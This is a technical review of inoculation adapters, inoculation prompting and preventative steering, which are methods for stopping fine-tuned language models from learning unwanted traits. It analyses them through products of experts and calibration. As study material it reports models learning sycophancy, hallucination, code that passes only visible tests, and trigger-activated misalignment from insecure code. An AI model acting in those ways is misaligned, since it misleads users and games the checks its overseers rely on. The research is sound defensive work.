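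The task data consisted of 50,000 answers in enciphered French, with no ordinary French words. The side module trained on about 48,000 answers that showed only the cipher. The wanted trait was coherent French, with or without the cipher, and the unwanted trait was the ability to write coherent answers in the cipher.

The researchers attached the side module during training and removed it afterwards. The main model had learned to answer in plain French, and it had learned much less of the cipher than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The inoculation prompt did not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

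However, even ordinary fine-tuning taught the cipher badly, so the module had only a partial skill to suppress. The ordinary model's decoded French scored close to 0 for quality after 5,000 examples, about 5 after 15,000 and a little over 20 after 50,000, presumably on a scale of 0 to 100. The results therefore show that a side module can slow the learning of a new skill, but not that it would still hold the skill back if training continued until an unprotected model had mastered it.

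The plain French is more surprising than the suppression. In a product of experts, training raises the main model's logits for the tokens in the training answers. Here those tokens spell enciphered words, so no training step would directly raise the logit of an ordinary French word. But the two adapters add their contributions inside the network, many layers before the output. The main adapter can apparently shift the answer towards French in earlier layers while the side module produces the enciphered spelling, so removing the side module leaves normally spelled French.

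The base-model setup needed an extra step because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. A side module trained on sycophantic conversations would learn to follow instructions as well as to flatter. Fine-tuning would then do less to teach the main adapter to follow instructions, and the model would lack that ability once the side module was removed. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it attached while they trained the side module. This left sycophancy as the main thing for the side module to learn. A developer could use the same method whenever the examples of unwanted behaviour also contain something useful.

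### Random and unrelated adapters

The suppression might be unrelated to what the side module has learned. Attaching any frozen adapter changes the network that the main adapter trains on, so the main adapter could come to depend on that change and stop working properly once the frozen adapter is removed. Riché and colleagues tested this with two kinds of control.

The first control was an adapter with random weights, scaled to the same L2 norm as the real side module. In every setup, the results were about the same as with no side module.

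The other control was an adapter trained on an unrelated trait. For example, the misalignment adapter was the control when the unwanted trait was writing in capitals, and the capitals adapter was the control when the unwanted trait was misalignment from financial advice. In several setups, the unrelated adapter reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but significantly less than the matching adapter did.

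The unrelated adapter is a more informative control than the random one. Random weights may not affect the network's output as much as trained weights of the same size, and they probably disturb it less consistently. An unrelated adapter changes the model's behaviour coherently, and it reduced the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Riché and colleagues suggest that the main model may have learned both traits partly on the condition that the adapter was present. If so, this could also explain some of the matching adapter's suppression of the unwanted trait and some of its poor retention of the wanted one. Only the matching adapter's advantage over the unrelated one seems to depend on having learned the right trait.

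Damage to the model's general abilities doesn't seem to explain the suppression. In every setup except the one with a base model, models trained with the side module gave answers at least as coherent as those from models trained on clean data.

### Gated adapters

Riché and colleagues tried to improve retention by adding a gate, much as learned-mixin adds one to the product of experts. In a gated inoculation adapter, or GIA, the gate at layer $\ell$ receives the activations $x_t$ for the current token and computes

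$$g_\ell(x_t) = \sigma(W_\ell x_t + b_\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a list of $r$ numbers, one for each of the adapter's $r$ ranks. The side module's contribution becomes

$$\Delta_\ell(x_t) = B_\ell\big(g_\ell(x_t) \odot A_\ell x_t\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The side module's own matrices, $A_\ell$ and $B_\ell$, stay frozen, and only $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ train. Every gate starts half open. The gates add about 5% to the side module's number of parameters, and the developer discards them along with the module.

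Unlike learned-mixin's single gate, GIA can turn down part of the side module for one token and leave it on for the next, but GIA cannot make the module stronger than it was after its own training. In the French sports data, the gate can close at the start of an answer, where the side module favours English, and open where the advice becomes reckless. The main adapter then learns French in a network closer to the one users will get.

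GIA has the same weakness as learned-mixin, because the gate could close while the main adapter learns the unwanted trait. Clark and colleagues used an entropy penalty to keep their gate open. Riché and colleagues instead set the gates' learning rate to 30 times the main adapter's, and say it is important that the gates learn faster. Presumably this lets the gates settle while the side module is still needed.

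The complementary-gated version, CGIA, has a separate gate for each weight matrix $m$ that carries an adapter. It also applies the complementary weight to the main adapter. If that weight is $1 - g$, the combined contribution is

$$\Delta_{\ell,m}(x_t) = B^{\text{side}}_{\ell,m}\big(g_{\ell,m} \odot A^{\text{side}}_{\ell,m}x_t\big) + B^{\text{main}}_{\ell,m}\big((1-g_{\ell,m}) \odot A^{\text{main}}_{\ell,m}x_t\big)$$

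where $g_{\ell,m}$ is computed from $x_t$ as before. Opening the gate now does two things. It strengthens the side module, which reduces the error, and it scales down whatever part of that error still reaches the main adapter. At a gate value of 0.9, both the main adapter's contribution and the gradient on its weights shrink to a tenth of what they would otherwise be, for the same error at the output. Where the gate is nearly closed, the main adapter trains almost normally.

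After training, the gates are removed and the main adapter runs at full strength on every token. On a token where the gate was at 0.9, the main adapter's contribution is now ten times as large as it was in training. The training loss does not directly control what the main adapter does at full strength on such tokens.

On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppresses the unwanted trait most but also retains the least of the wanted one. GIA and CGIA retain more of the wanted trait, about as much as preventative steering and concept ablation or more. But they also leave more hidden triggers that bring the unwanted behaviour back, especially CGIA. In the earlier twelve-setup version of the paper, GIA had the best overall balance of suppression and retention, but its advantage over the plain adapter was not statistically significant.

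## Does the product-of-experts account carry over to adapters?

Riché and colleagues present inoculation adapters as an extension of inoculation prompting. They cite some research on shortcuts, but none of the papers on products of experts or learned-mixin. Those debiasing methods resemble inoculation adapters, but they add two predictors at the output, while an adapter changes the activations inside the network, so its effect on the output depends on the later layers. The derivation below, which links the two approaches, is original and untested.

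### From weights to logits

Let $W$ stand for the weights of the fixed network, $S$ for the changes that the side module makes to them, and $M$ for the changes that the main adapter makes. Let $z$ be the logits for some input. If small changes to the weights change the logits roughly in proportion, then

$$z(W+S+M) \approx z(W) + JS + JM$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The combined logits are then the sum of a term from the original network, a term from the side module and a term from the main adapter. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this is a product of experts. Writing $p_W$ for the original network's probabilities, and likewise for the others,

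$$\hat p \;\propto\; p_{W+M} \cdot \frac{p_{W+S}}{p_W}$$

The first factor is the model the developer deploys. The second is the expert the developer removes, which is a word's probability with the side module divided by its probability without it. If the side module raises the probability of a reckless word from 0.05 to 0.90, the ratio is 18. If it leaves a French opening word at 0.02, the ratio is 1 and the main adapter has to learn that word by itself. Clark and colleagues arrived at a similar formula, which divides the bias-only model's probability by the label's frequency. Here the divisor is the original network's prediction.

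The product-of-experts account of the gradient needs no approximation, because the gradient at the logits is always the combined prediction minus the target, wherever in the network the side module acts. The approximation matters for whether the main adapter contributes the same thing to the logits after the side module is removed as it did during training.

### The initial loss

The simplest prediction is that the loss at the start of training will be lower with the side module attached. This held in most of the nine setups that Riché and colleagues tested.

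This is weak support for a product of experts in particular. Any module that predicts part of the training data lowers the loss, and a good inoculation prompt should do the same. We also can't tell from the initial loss whether the two adapters' contributions are additive, because the main adapter contributes nothing at that point.

The setups where the loss was not lower aren't necessarily evidence against the account either. Suppose 10 of the 100 words in an answer are reckless, and the side module raises the probability of each from 0.05 to 0.90, which lowers the loss on each by 2.89. If the module also raises the loss on the other 90 words by 0.32 each, the average loss hardly changes, even though training now pushes the main adapter much less towards recklessness. A module trained on English conversations could easily raise the loss on the other words in this way when the text is French.

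A better test would measure the loss separately on the words that express the unwanted behaviour. If the account is right, setups with a larger drop on those words should show stronger suppression. Riché and colleagues plot the loss throughout training for every setup, but only as a total.

### What disappears with the side module

The exact difference between the real network and a product of experts is

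$$I = z(W+S+M) - z(W+S) - z(W+M) + z(W)$$

For small changes, this interaction is approximately $S^{\top} H M$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of a given logit. It involves both adapters, so it vanishes when the developer removes the side module. The other second-order terms involve only $S$ or only $M$, so each becomes part of one expert. The network can therefore be quite nonlinear and still behave like a product of experts, as long as $I$ is small.

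Take a network with a single logit, $z = uw$, where both weights start at 1. The side module raises $w$ to 3, and the main adapter raises $u$ to 1.5.

| Attached | $u$ | $w$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Side module | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Main adapter | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The main adapter adds 1.5 to the logit with the side module attached, but only 0.5 without it. Detaching the module therefore removes two thirds of the main adapter's effect on that logit, which is leftover unwanted learning if the logit belongs to a reckless word and wanted learning if it belongs to a French word.

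Training also tends to use the interaction. The gradient on $u$ is the error multiplied by $w$, so tripling $w$ triples the step for a given error. The main adapter therefore learns fastest through the parts of the network that the side module has amplified, and what it learns there depends most on the side module staying in place. The interaction can also have the opposite sign. If the side module had lowered $w$ to 0.5, the main adapter would add 0.25 during training and 0.5 afterwards, so removing the module would strengthen what the main adapter learned.

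Riché and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why their adapters suppress unwanted traits better than prompts do. One is that an adapter elicits the trait more strongly than a prompt. The other, which describes the favourable case, is that the main adapter builds any leftover unwanted learning on top of the side module, so this learning becomes useless once the module is removed. The same process could explain some of the method's poor retention.

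The researchers' control with an unrelated adapter fits an interaction between the two adapters better than it fits a pure product of experts. An adapter that has learned to write in capitals shouldn't make reckless financial advice much more predictable, so a product of experts would give little or no suppression. But unrelated adapters had some effect on both traits. If the main model learned the traits partly on the condition that the adapter was present, as the researchers suggest, that would mathematically be an interaction.

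The interaction probably helped in the cipher experiment. When a main adapter changes the language in earlier layers and a side module does the spelling in later ones, their combined output is not a sum of two predictions, which is why removing the module could leave plain French.

*Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) derives a similar interaction term, but for the loss. It combines two LoRA adapters in one generator and treats the interaction as the only drawback. A side module, however, needs an interaction in the loss, because without one the main adapter would get the same gradient whether or not the module was attached. The method therefore needs a loss that isn't additive even though the logits are. Cross-entropy is such a loss, since its gradient shrinks as the combined prediction improves.

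### When the contributions add up

Several groups have tested how close fine-tuning comes to the linear approximation. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per label, in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They counted a task as approximately linear if the linear version of the model achieved at least half the improvement from real fine-tuning and the derivatives changed little during training. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met both criteria, a modest result given how lenient the first is.

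In their theory, fine-tuning is close to linear when the original model is already nearly right, because the model then needs to change very little. By that reasoning, the linear approximation should be better for recklessness, where the side module has already removed most of the error, than for French, where the error is still large.

A developer can make training more linear by keeping the weights close to where they started. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base with a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. On a grammar-judgment task, a fairly strong penalty reduced the gap between the model and its linear version from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. An even stronger penalty reduced the gap only slightly further, to 1.06, and lowered accuracy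 to 75%. On film reviews, weak penalties increased the gap from 2.79 to as much as 3.40 before stronger ones reduced it.

Contributions can also add up in a network that is far from linear. Task arithmetic is the practice of adding together the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to get a model that can do all the tasks. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this with eight image tasks on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. One version of CLIP averaged 48.4% accuracy on the tasks before fine-tuning. Adding all eight weight changes raised this to 71.4%, but applying the same changes to the linear version of the network gave only 57.1%, so the nonlinear parts evidently helped. Fine-tuning the linear version directly and adding the resulting weight changes gave 76.5%.

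"Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space" attributes the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, where each task's weight change affects the network only on that task's inputs. This property held well near the starting weights but broke down when the changes were scaled beyond their trained size. The French sports data is a harder case because French and recklessness occur in the same answers, so the two adapters can't avoid interfering with each other by acting on different inputs.

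The evidence from averaging weights is more encouraging, but it involves smaller changes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* that averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned on different tasks gives approximately the average of their activations at each layer. An average contains each weight change at half strength, while the side-module recipe applies both at full strength. *Model soups* (2022) compares averaging the weights of fine-tuned image models with averaging their logits. Both methods gave similar accuracy at small learning rates, but averaging logits was more accurate at high ones.

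A growing interaction could also explain why suppression nearly disappeared at high learning rates in the experiments by Rosati's group.

The research on combining adapters in language models is less encouraging. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports conflicts between merged adapters in the final layers and disputes the assumption that adapters combine linearly. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) also warns that simply adding weight changes tends to cause interference, and proposes a penalty during linearised fine-tuning to limit it. These conflicts arise from combining adapters that were trained separately. In the side-module recipe, the main adapter trains with the module attached and can compensate for any conflict, so the problem would appear only when the developer removes the module.

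The interaction doesn't seem predictable from how much two adapters' weights overlap. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) found that overlap poorly predicted how well adapters worked together in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This is weak evidence, since the merged models answered only about 1% of the test questions correctly. But the formula gives a reason to expect the same result, because $S^{\top} H M$ depends on the network's second derivatives as well as on the two sets of weights.

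The additive account is most credible for short training runs at low learning rates. Even then, the side module has to alter the model's behaviour drastically to be useful, so it is not a small change. A researcher could measure the interaction with little compute by running the same text through the original network, the network with each adapter alone and the network with both, then comparing the logits. Riché and colleagues don't report this comparison.

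### Comparing the gates

The gated inoculation adapters, GIA and CGIA, resemble learned-mixin, but their gates can do different things.

| | Learned-mixin | GIA | CGIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate values | One per example | One per rank in each layer, for each token | One per rank in each adapted weight matrix, for each token |
| Range | 0 or more, with no upper limit | Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
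| Direct effect on the main model | None | None | Multiplies the main adapter's contribution by $1-g$ |
| Protection against closing | Entropy penalty, in one version | Gates learn 30 times as fast as the main adapter | Same as GIA |

At rank 32, in a network with 28 layers such as Qwen2.5-7B, GIA computes 896 gate values for every token. This makes it more selective than learned-mixin, which has a single gate, but also less constrained. At least in the additive approximation, separate gates for each rank can reverse the module's effect on a word's logit, which a single gate can't do. For example, if one rank adds 3 to a reckless word's logit and another subtracts 1, closing the gate on the first changes the module's total effect from adding 2 to subtracting 1.

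GIA also can't compensate for a weak side module by amplifying it, as learned-mixin's gate did on Adversarial SQuAD.

Gate collapse, the weakness that GIA shares with learned-mixin, is a real possibility here. The main adapter has the same rank as the side module and modifies the same matrices, so it could copy some or all of what the module does while the gates close. This would move the results towards those of ordinary fine-tuning, with weaker suppression and better retention, which is the pattern Riché and colleagues found. But the collapse can't have been complete, because CGIA still suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering while retaining about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning.

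The half-open start could produce the same pattern without any collapse. Suppose again that the full side module raises a reckless word's probability from 0.05 to 0.90. In the additive approximation, a module at half strength raises it only to about 0.41, so the error is −0.59 instead of −0.10. The main adapter could therefore learn a good deal of recklessness before the gates fully open. In CGIA, the main adapter's return to full strength after training could also cause the pattern.

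Gate values would help to tell these explanations apart. If collapse is the cause, gates on reckless words should close as training goes on. Under the other two explanations, those gates could open and stay open, and the damage would come from the first few steps or from removing the gates. Riché and colleagues don't report gate values.

They also don't compare GIA with an ungated side module at a fixed half strength. Like GIA, such a module should suppress less and retain more than one at full strength, so it is unclear how much GIA gains from choosing where to apply the module. Adding a penalty for closed gates would also be a useful test. If the penalty raised GIA's suppression to the plain adapter's level, collapse would be the most likely explanation for GIA's weaker suppression.

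## When the module fits the behaviour only partly

A side module at half strength leaves some of the unwanted behaviour for the main model to learn. A module that is too strong teaches the main model to avoid the behaviour more than the data justify.

Take a classifier with three classes and a shortcut that points to the right class 90% of the time. Each of the other two classes is right 5% of the time. Suppose the rest of the input carries no information and training continues until the combined prediction matches these frequencies. The combined prediction is proportional to the main model's probabilities $p$ times the module's probabilities $b$, so the main model has to learn the true frequencies $t$ divided by the module's probabilities:

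$$p_j \propto \frac{t_j}{b_j}$$

If the module gives the three classes 60%, 20% and 20%, the ratios are 1.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After rescaling, the main model gives the shortcut's class 75%. If the module gives 98%, 1% and 1%, the ratios are 0.92, 5 and 5, and the main model gives the shortcut's class only about 8%, which means it has learned to predict against the shortcut.

| Module's probability for the shortcut's class | Main model's probability after removal |
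|---|---|
| 33% (no preference) | 90% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 8% |

The main model is left with no preference only if the module gives the shortcut's class exactly 90%. Overconfidence skews the main model more per percentage point than underconfidence, because the main model's preference depends on the odds. If the module gives 60%, which is 30 points too low, the main model favours the shortcut's class by 6 to 1 over each alternative. If it gives 98%, which is 8 points too high, the main model favours each alternative over the shortcut's class by 5.4 to 1.

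Over-correction develops more slowly, though. At the start of training, the 60% module leaves an average upward push of 0.30 on the shortcut's logit, while the 98% module leaves a downward push of only 0.08. A short training run might therefore stop well before the main model reaches 8%.

Real inputs contain other evidence that can outweigh the leftover preference. After training with the 98% module, the main model predicts the shortcut's class only if the rest of the input favours that class by more than 5.4 to 1. A module can also be right on average but wrong for recognisable kinds of input, which caused the over-correction in the two-token test by Clark's group.

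### Calibrating the module

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that classes to which it gives 70% are correct 70% of the time. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong and colleagues (2021) proved that debiasing can be less effective when the bias-only model, which serves as the side module, gives inaccurate probabilities. They also found that existing bias-only models give inaccurate probabilities. After training the module, they therefore adjust its probabilities to match the observed frequencies, and then train the main model.

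The simplest adjustment of this kind, temperature scaling, raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them. In the example above, a power of 0.63 turns 98%, 1% and 1% into 90%, 5% and 5%, and a power of 2.63 turns 60%, 20% and 20% into the same values. Dirichlet calibration applies a fitted linear function to the module's log-probabilities, so it can correct some classes more than others.

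In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, calibration improved debiasing on natural language inference and fact-checking but did little for images. Learned-mixin did not share the improvement. This makes sense because its gate already raises the module's probabilities to a power that it learns separately for each input. Calibration may not explain the whole improvement, since Dirichlet calibration also made the module more accurate. Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it never changes which class the module ranks first.

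Another way to limit over-correction is to mix the product's loss with the ordinary loss, so that the main model learns a little of the shortcut. *Guide the Learner* sets the mix for each example, giving the product's loss more weight the more the same words influenced both models' predictions. This method scored 68.1% on HANS, the same as the plain product, and 82.8% on ordinary MNLI data, where the plain product scored 81.1%. On a fact-checking test with balanced wording, it scored 67.0%, compared with 65.2% for a fixed mix, but scores varied by about two points between runs.

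### Inoculation prompting

Calibration is harder in a language model, because a behaviour such as recklessness consists of many word choices and the right probability for each is unknown. Researchers can still make the unwanted behaviour stronger or weaker during training and measure what the model learns. Most of the evidence comes from prompts.

Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, introduced the method at the same time in 2025. In inoculation prompting, an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour does the job of a side module but has no weights of its own. Its effect can't be frozen because it depends on the same weights that training changes.

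In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish, all in capital letters, then tested it on general conversation. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalise, the model later answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen when they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

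Another experiment suggests that an inoculation prompt's effect depends on the behaviour the model has learned to associate with it. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of the two sentences as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but not in a model that hadn't learned the association. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Because the prompt stays the same and only the learned association changes, this is better evidence of causation than a comparison of different prompts.

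### Stronger prompts suppress more

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly various instructions elicited an unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, then used each one as an inoculation prompt. The correlations below show how well the strength of elicitation predicted the prompt's success.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
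| Replies to Reddit posts | Harassment | 0.69 |
| Maths problems with a proposed solution | Agreeing with wrong solutions | 0.57 |
| Programming problems | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |

These comparisons include some neutral and unrelated instructions, which neither elicit the behaviour nor suppress it. Part of the correlation therefore reflects the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Among relevant prompts, wording can affect suppression in ways that elicitation doesn't predict. In the maths setting, three instructions elicited a lot of sycophancy but suppressed it poorly. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

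A prompt can also cover only one part of a behaviour. In the maths setting, the model's training answers both praised the user and agreed with the proposed solution. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise the model learned but mostly left its agreement with wrong solutions unchanged. This kind of partial fit differs from low confidence, and a stronger instruction wouldn't fix it.

In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues propose a simple formula for these effects. Let $T$ be the strength of a behaviour. Then

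$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{elicited}})$$

Both terms on the left refer to the model without the prompt. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the strength of the behaviour in the training answers, $T_{\text{elicited}}$ is its strength when the original model receives the prompt, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone.

If $T$ is measured in log-odds and $k$ is 1, the formula gives the same result as a product of experts for a choice between two options. Written with odds, it becomes

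$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\text{odds}_{\text{data}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{elicited}}}$$

Suppose a model originally chooses a reckless word 5% of the time and the training data contain it 90% of the time. If the prompt or side module raises the probability to 90%, the model still chooses the word 5% of the time after training. Raising the probability only to 60% leaves the model at 24%, and raising it to 98% leaves the model at 1%.

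The formula may also explain an apparent exception. None of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B, a base model, write code that passed only the visible test, so elicitation couldn't predict which prompt would work best. Yet the prompts reduced the behaviour after fine-tuning, and two of the four produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original. A prompt that raised the probability of such code from 0.1% to 5% would rarely produce any in a small sample, and it would hardly reduce the error at the start of training. But if 90% of the training data show the behaviour, the formula gives a final rate of 15% instead of 90%. Nobody has checked whether the prompts changed the probabilities this way.

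Wichers and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-4.1 mini with 32 combinations of training data, prompt and measured trait. They measured $T$ with ratings from 0 to 100 and found that $k$ was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. When the training answers were both playful and brief, a prompt requesting brevity suppressed nearly all of the brevity and kept most of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt requesting playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy that training was meant to teach.

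Some behaviours cannot be elicited by instruction. In the hate-speech setup, the safety-trained model refused the inoculation prompt's instruction to write hate speech. Riché and colleagues found that the prompt failed to suppress what the model learned from the data, but their frozen adapters did suppress it. An adapter can be trained to produce the behaviour even if the original model would refuse.

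Longer training may weaken a prompt's protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments with Reddit replies and programming problems, and suggest that training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. A partial fit would add to the problem, because it leaves part of the behaviour for the model to learn, and longer training gives it more time to do so.

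### Preventative steering

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the strength of the unwanted behaviour easier to control. To strengthen it, the developer can raise the coefficient that multiplies the added activation vector instead of searching for a better-worded prompt.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, varied the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, fine-tuning raised these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The first two columns of figures show the trait levels that remained at a coefficient of 3. The last two show how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, after training on the hallucination data.

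| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Even the highest coefficient left much of each trait in place, so the vectors seem to have been too weak or to have matched the behaviour poorly. Riché and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 in their comparison, but coefficients from different studies aren't directly comparable because the effect also depends on the vector's length and the layer it's added to.

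The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals appeared by a steering coefficient of 1.25, when the models still showed the hallucination trait more than 96% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and that steering counteracted this. In that case, the vector was a good match for something in the data other than the trait it was supposed to represent, which it matched poorly.

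More steering didn't always help. Attack success on Llama fell to 14.5% at a steering coefficient of 2.25 and then rose to 22.0%. The sycophancy vector had mixed side effects on Llama, raising attack success from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowering compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small changes like these are uncertain.

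A fixed vector can also be too weak in one context and too strong in another. Suppose it adds 2 to the log-odds of a reckless word everywhere, and the training data contain that word 90% of the time in each of three contexts. The original model's probabilities for the word are 5%, 50% and 90%, which the vector raises to 28%, 88% and 98.5%. By the odds formula, the fine-tuned model's probability is 55% in all three contexts after the vector is removed. The model is then far more reckless than the original in the first context, slightly more in the second and much less in the third. A side adapter can vary its effect with the context, but not necessarily by the right amount.

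### Whether language models over-correct

There is little direct evidence of over-correction in language models. Wichers and colleagues report one case, which they call overinoculation, from their experiments with GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt elicited more of a trait than the training answers contained, and training with the prompt then reduced the trait, as their formula predicts. The setting was artificial, but the case shows that the effect can occur.

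No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction for a frozen adapter by increasing its strength until it exceeded the behaviour in the training data. The steering experiments come closest, but Tang and colleagues stopped their sweep while the vectors were still only partially suppressing the traits. Attack success fell very low on the two Qwen models, but there is no way to tell whether this was over-correction because the audit doesn't include attack success for the original models.

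Many of the usual measurements would also miss over-correction:

- Misalignment often starts at or near 0%, so it has no room to fall further. Riché and colleagues also clip suppression at 1 in their averages, which would hide any excess.
- In the maths setting, Wichers and colleagues counted how often the model agreed with wrong solutions. A model that had learned to contradict users even when they were right would have scored well.
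- In the restaurant setting, reviews that mention ambiance have high ratings in training and lower ones in the test. Over-correction could raise accuracy on such a test, as it did on VQA-CP.

A better test would use a behaviour that the original model shows fairly often, and where both too much and too little are mistakes. Agreement with users is a good candidate, because a model should agree with correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. A researcher could multiply a frozen adapter's contribution by different constants during training, then remove the adapter and measure how often the model accepts incorrect solutions and rejects correct ones. If the product-of-experts account is right, the model should start to reject correct solutions once the adapter elicits more agreement than the training data contain.

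### When only some examples show the behaviour

Over-correction is most likely in mixed data, where a module that suits the bad examples is too strong for the rest. Suppose half the training examples contain a reckless word and half contain a safe one in the same place, and the main model can't tell in advance which one is coming. A module that gives the reckless word a 90% probability on every example is far above the correct 50%. By the odds formula, a main model that originally chose the reckless word 5% of the time ends at 0.6%.

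The same calculation applies to behaviours that are sometimes appropriate, such as agreement, where a drop below the original level could be a problem even if it may seem harmless for recklessness. The module also makes the clean examples harder to predict, so part of the main model's training goes to correcting the module's mistakes.

The extreme case is data with none of the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues trained on clean data with inoculation prompts in all four settings and found no significant loss of task performance, but in the Reddit setting the model was worse at following instructions on a separate test. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, also looked for side effects of steering on benign data. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier tests of preventative steering had measured only its effect on capabilities. Tests of task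 performance and capabilities are not well suited to finding a model that has learned to avoid a behaviour too much.

Applying a single prompt to every example can still work on mixed data. When half the programming solutions were correct and half passed only the visible test, every inoculation prompt that Wichers and colleagues tried produced a better model than the original.

Selective inoculation instead uses the prompt only on the examples that show the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested this on maths answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples carried an instruction to answer in Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French, and the reverse also worked. The inoculated half therefore did little harm, but a developer could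 presumably have got the same result by deleting it.

Selective inoculation is more useful when the bad examples also contain something worth learning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues studied data in which 95% of the examples showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% showed only the wanted one. Deleting the mixed examples left too little data. Training on the clean 5% for as many steps as the other methods used taught the model more of the wanted trait than a short run did, but the quality of its answers fell substantially. Their stratified method, described earlier, uses both the mixed and the clean examples.

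Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that part of that method's benefit comes from repeating the clean examples, which helped even when every example kept the inoculation prompt. The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. When the researchers replaced clean French answers with neutral ones that showed neither the wanted nor the unwanted trait, the model hardly learned to use French.

A developer may not be able to sort the examples perfectly, and it is safer to inoculate the doubtful ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that the unwanted trait increased substantially when mixed examples received ordinary prompts by mistake, but changed little when clean examples received the inoculation prompt. The researchers also replaced up to half of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. The unwanted trait weakened under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the share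 replaced, and stayed low on average under ordinary prompts. It was already so low under ordinary prompts that over-correction would have been hard to see.

Sometimes the prompt itself can separate examples that show the unwanted behaviour from those that don't. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, where the user's request contained a trigger, with 6,000 examples of secure code that had no trigger. An instruction to be malicious on every request did little to stop the trigger from causing misalignment. An instruction to be malicious only when the request contained an unusual token worked well, even though it didn't name the trigger and the researchers added it to every example. The condition in the instruction serves the same purpose as learned-mixin's gate, provided the developer can describe when the unwanted behaviour occurs.

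## When the data or the deployment differs from the module's training

A side module that fits the unwanted behaviour well at the end of its training can still fail later. The task data may differ from the examples the module learned from. Fine-tuning also changes the network around the module, and detaching the module before deployment changes the network again.

### Different training data

Riché and colleagues built a matched module for six of their nine setups to see how much was lost by training the side module on different conversations from the main adapter. Each matched module was trained on the same user questions as the task data, with answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. In the French sports setup, these were harmful answers to the sports questions, but not in French.

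The matched modules did not suppress the unwanted trait significantly more, and the two averages fell within each other's confidence intervals. The same held for GIA, the version with trained gates. Developers could therefore train one module on general harmfulness and reuse it on many datasets.

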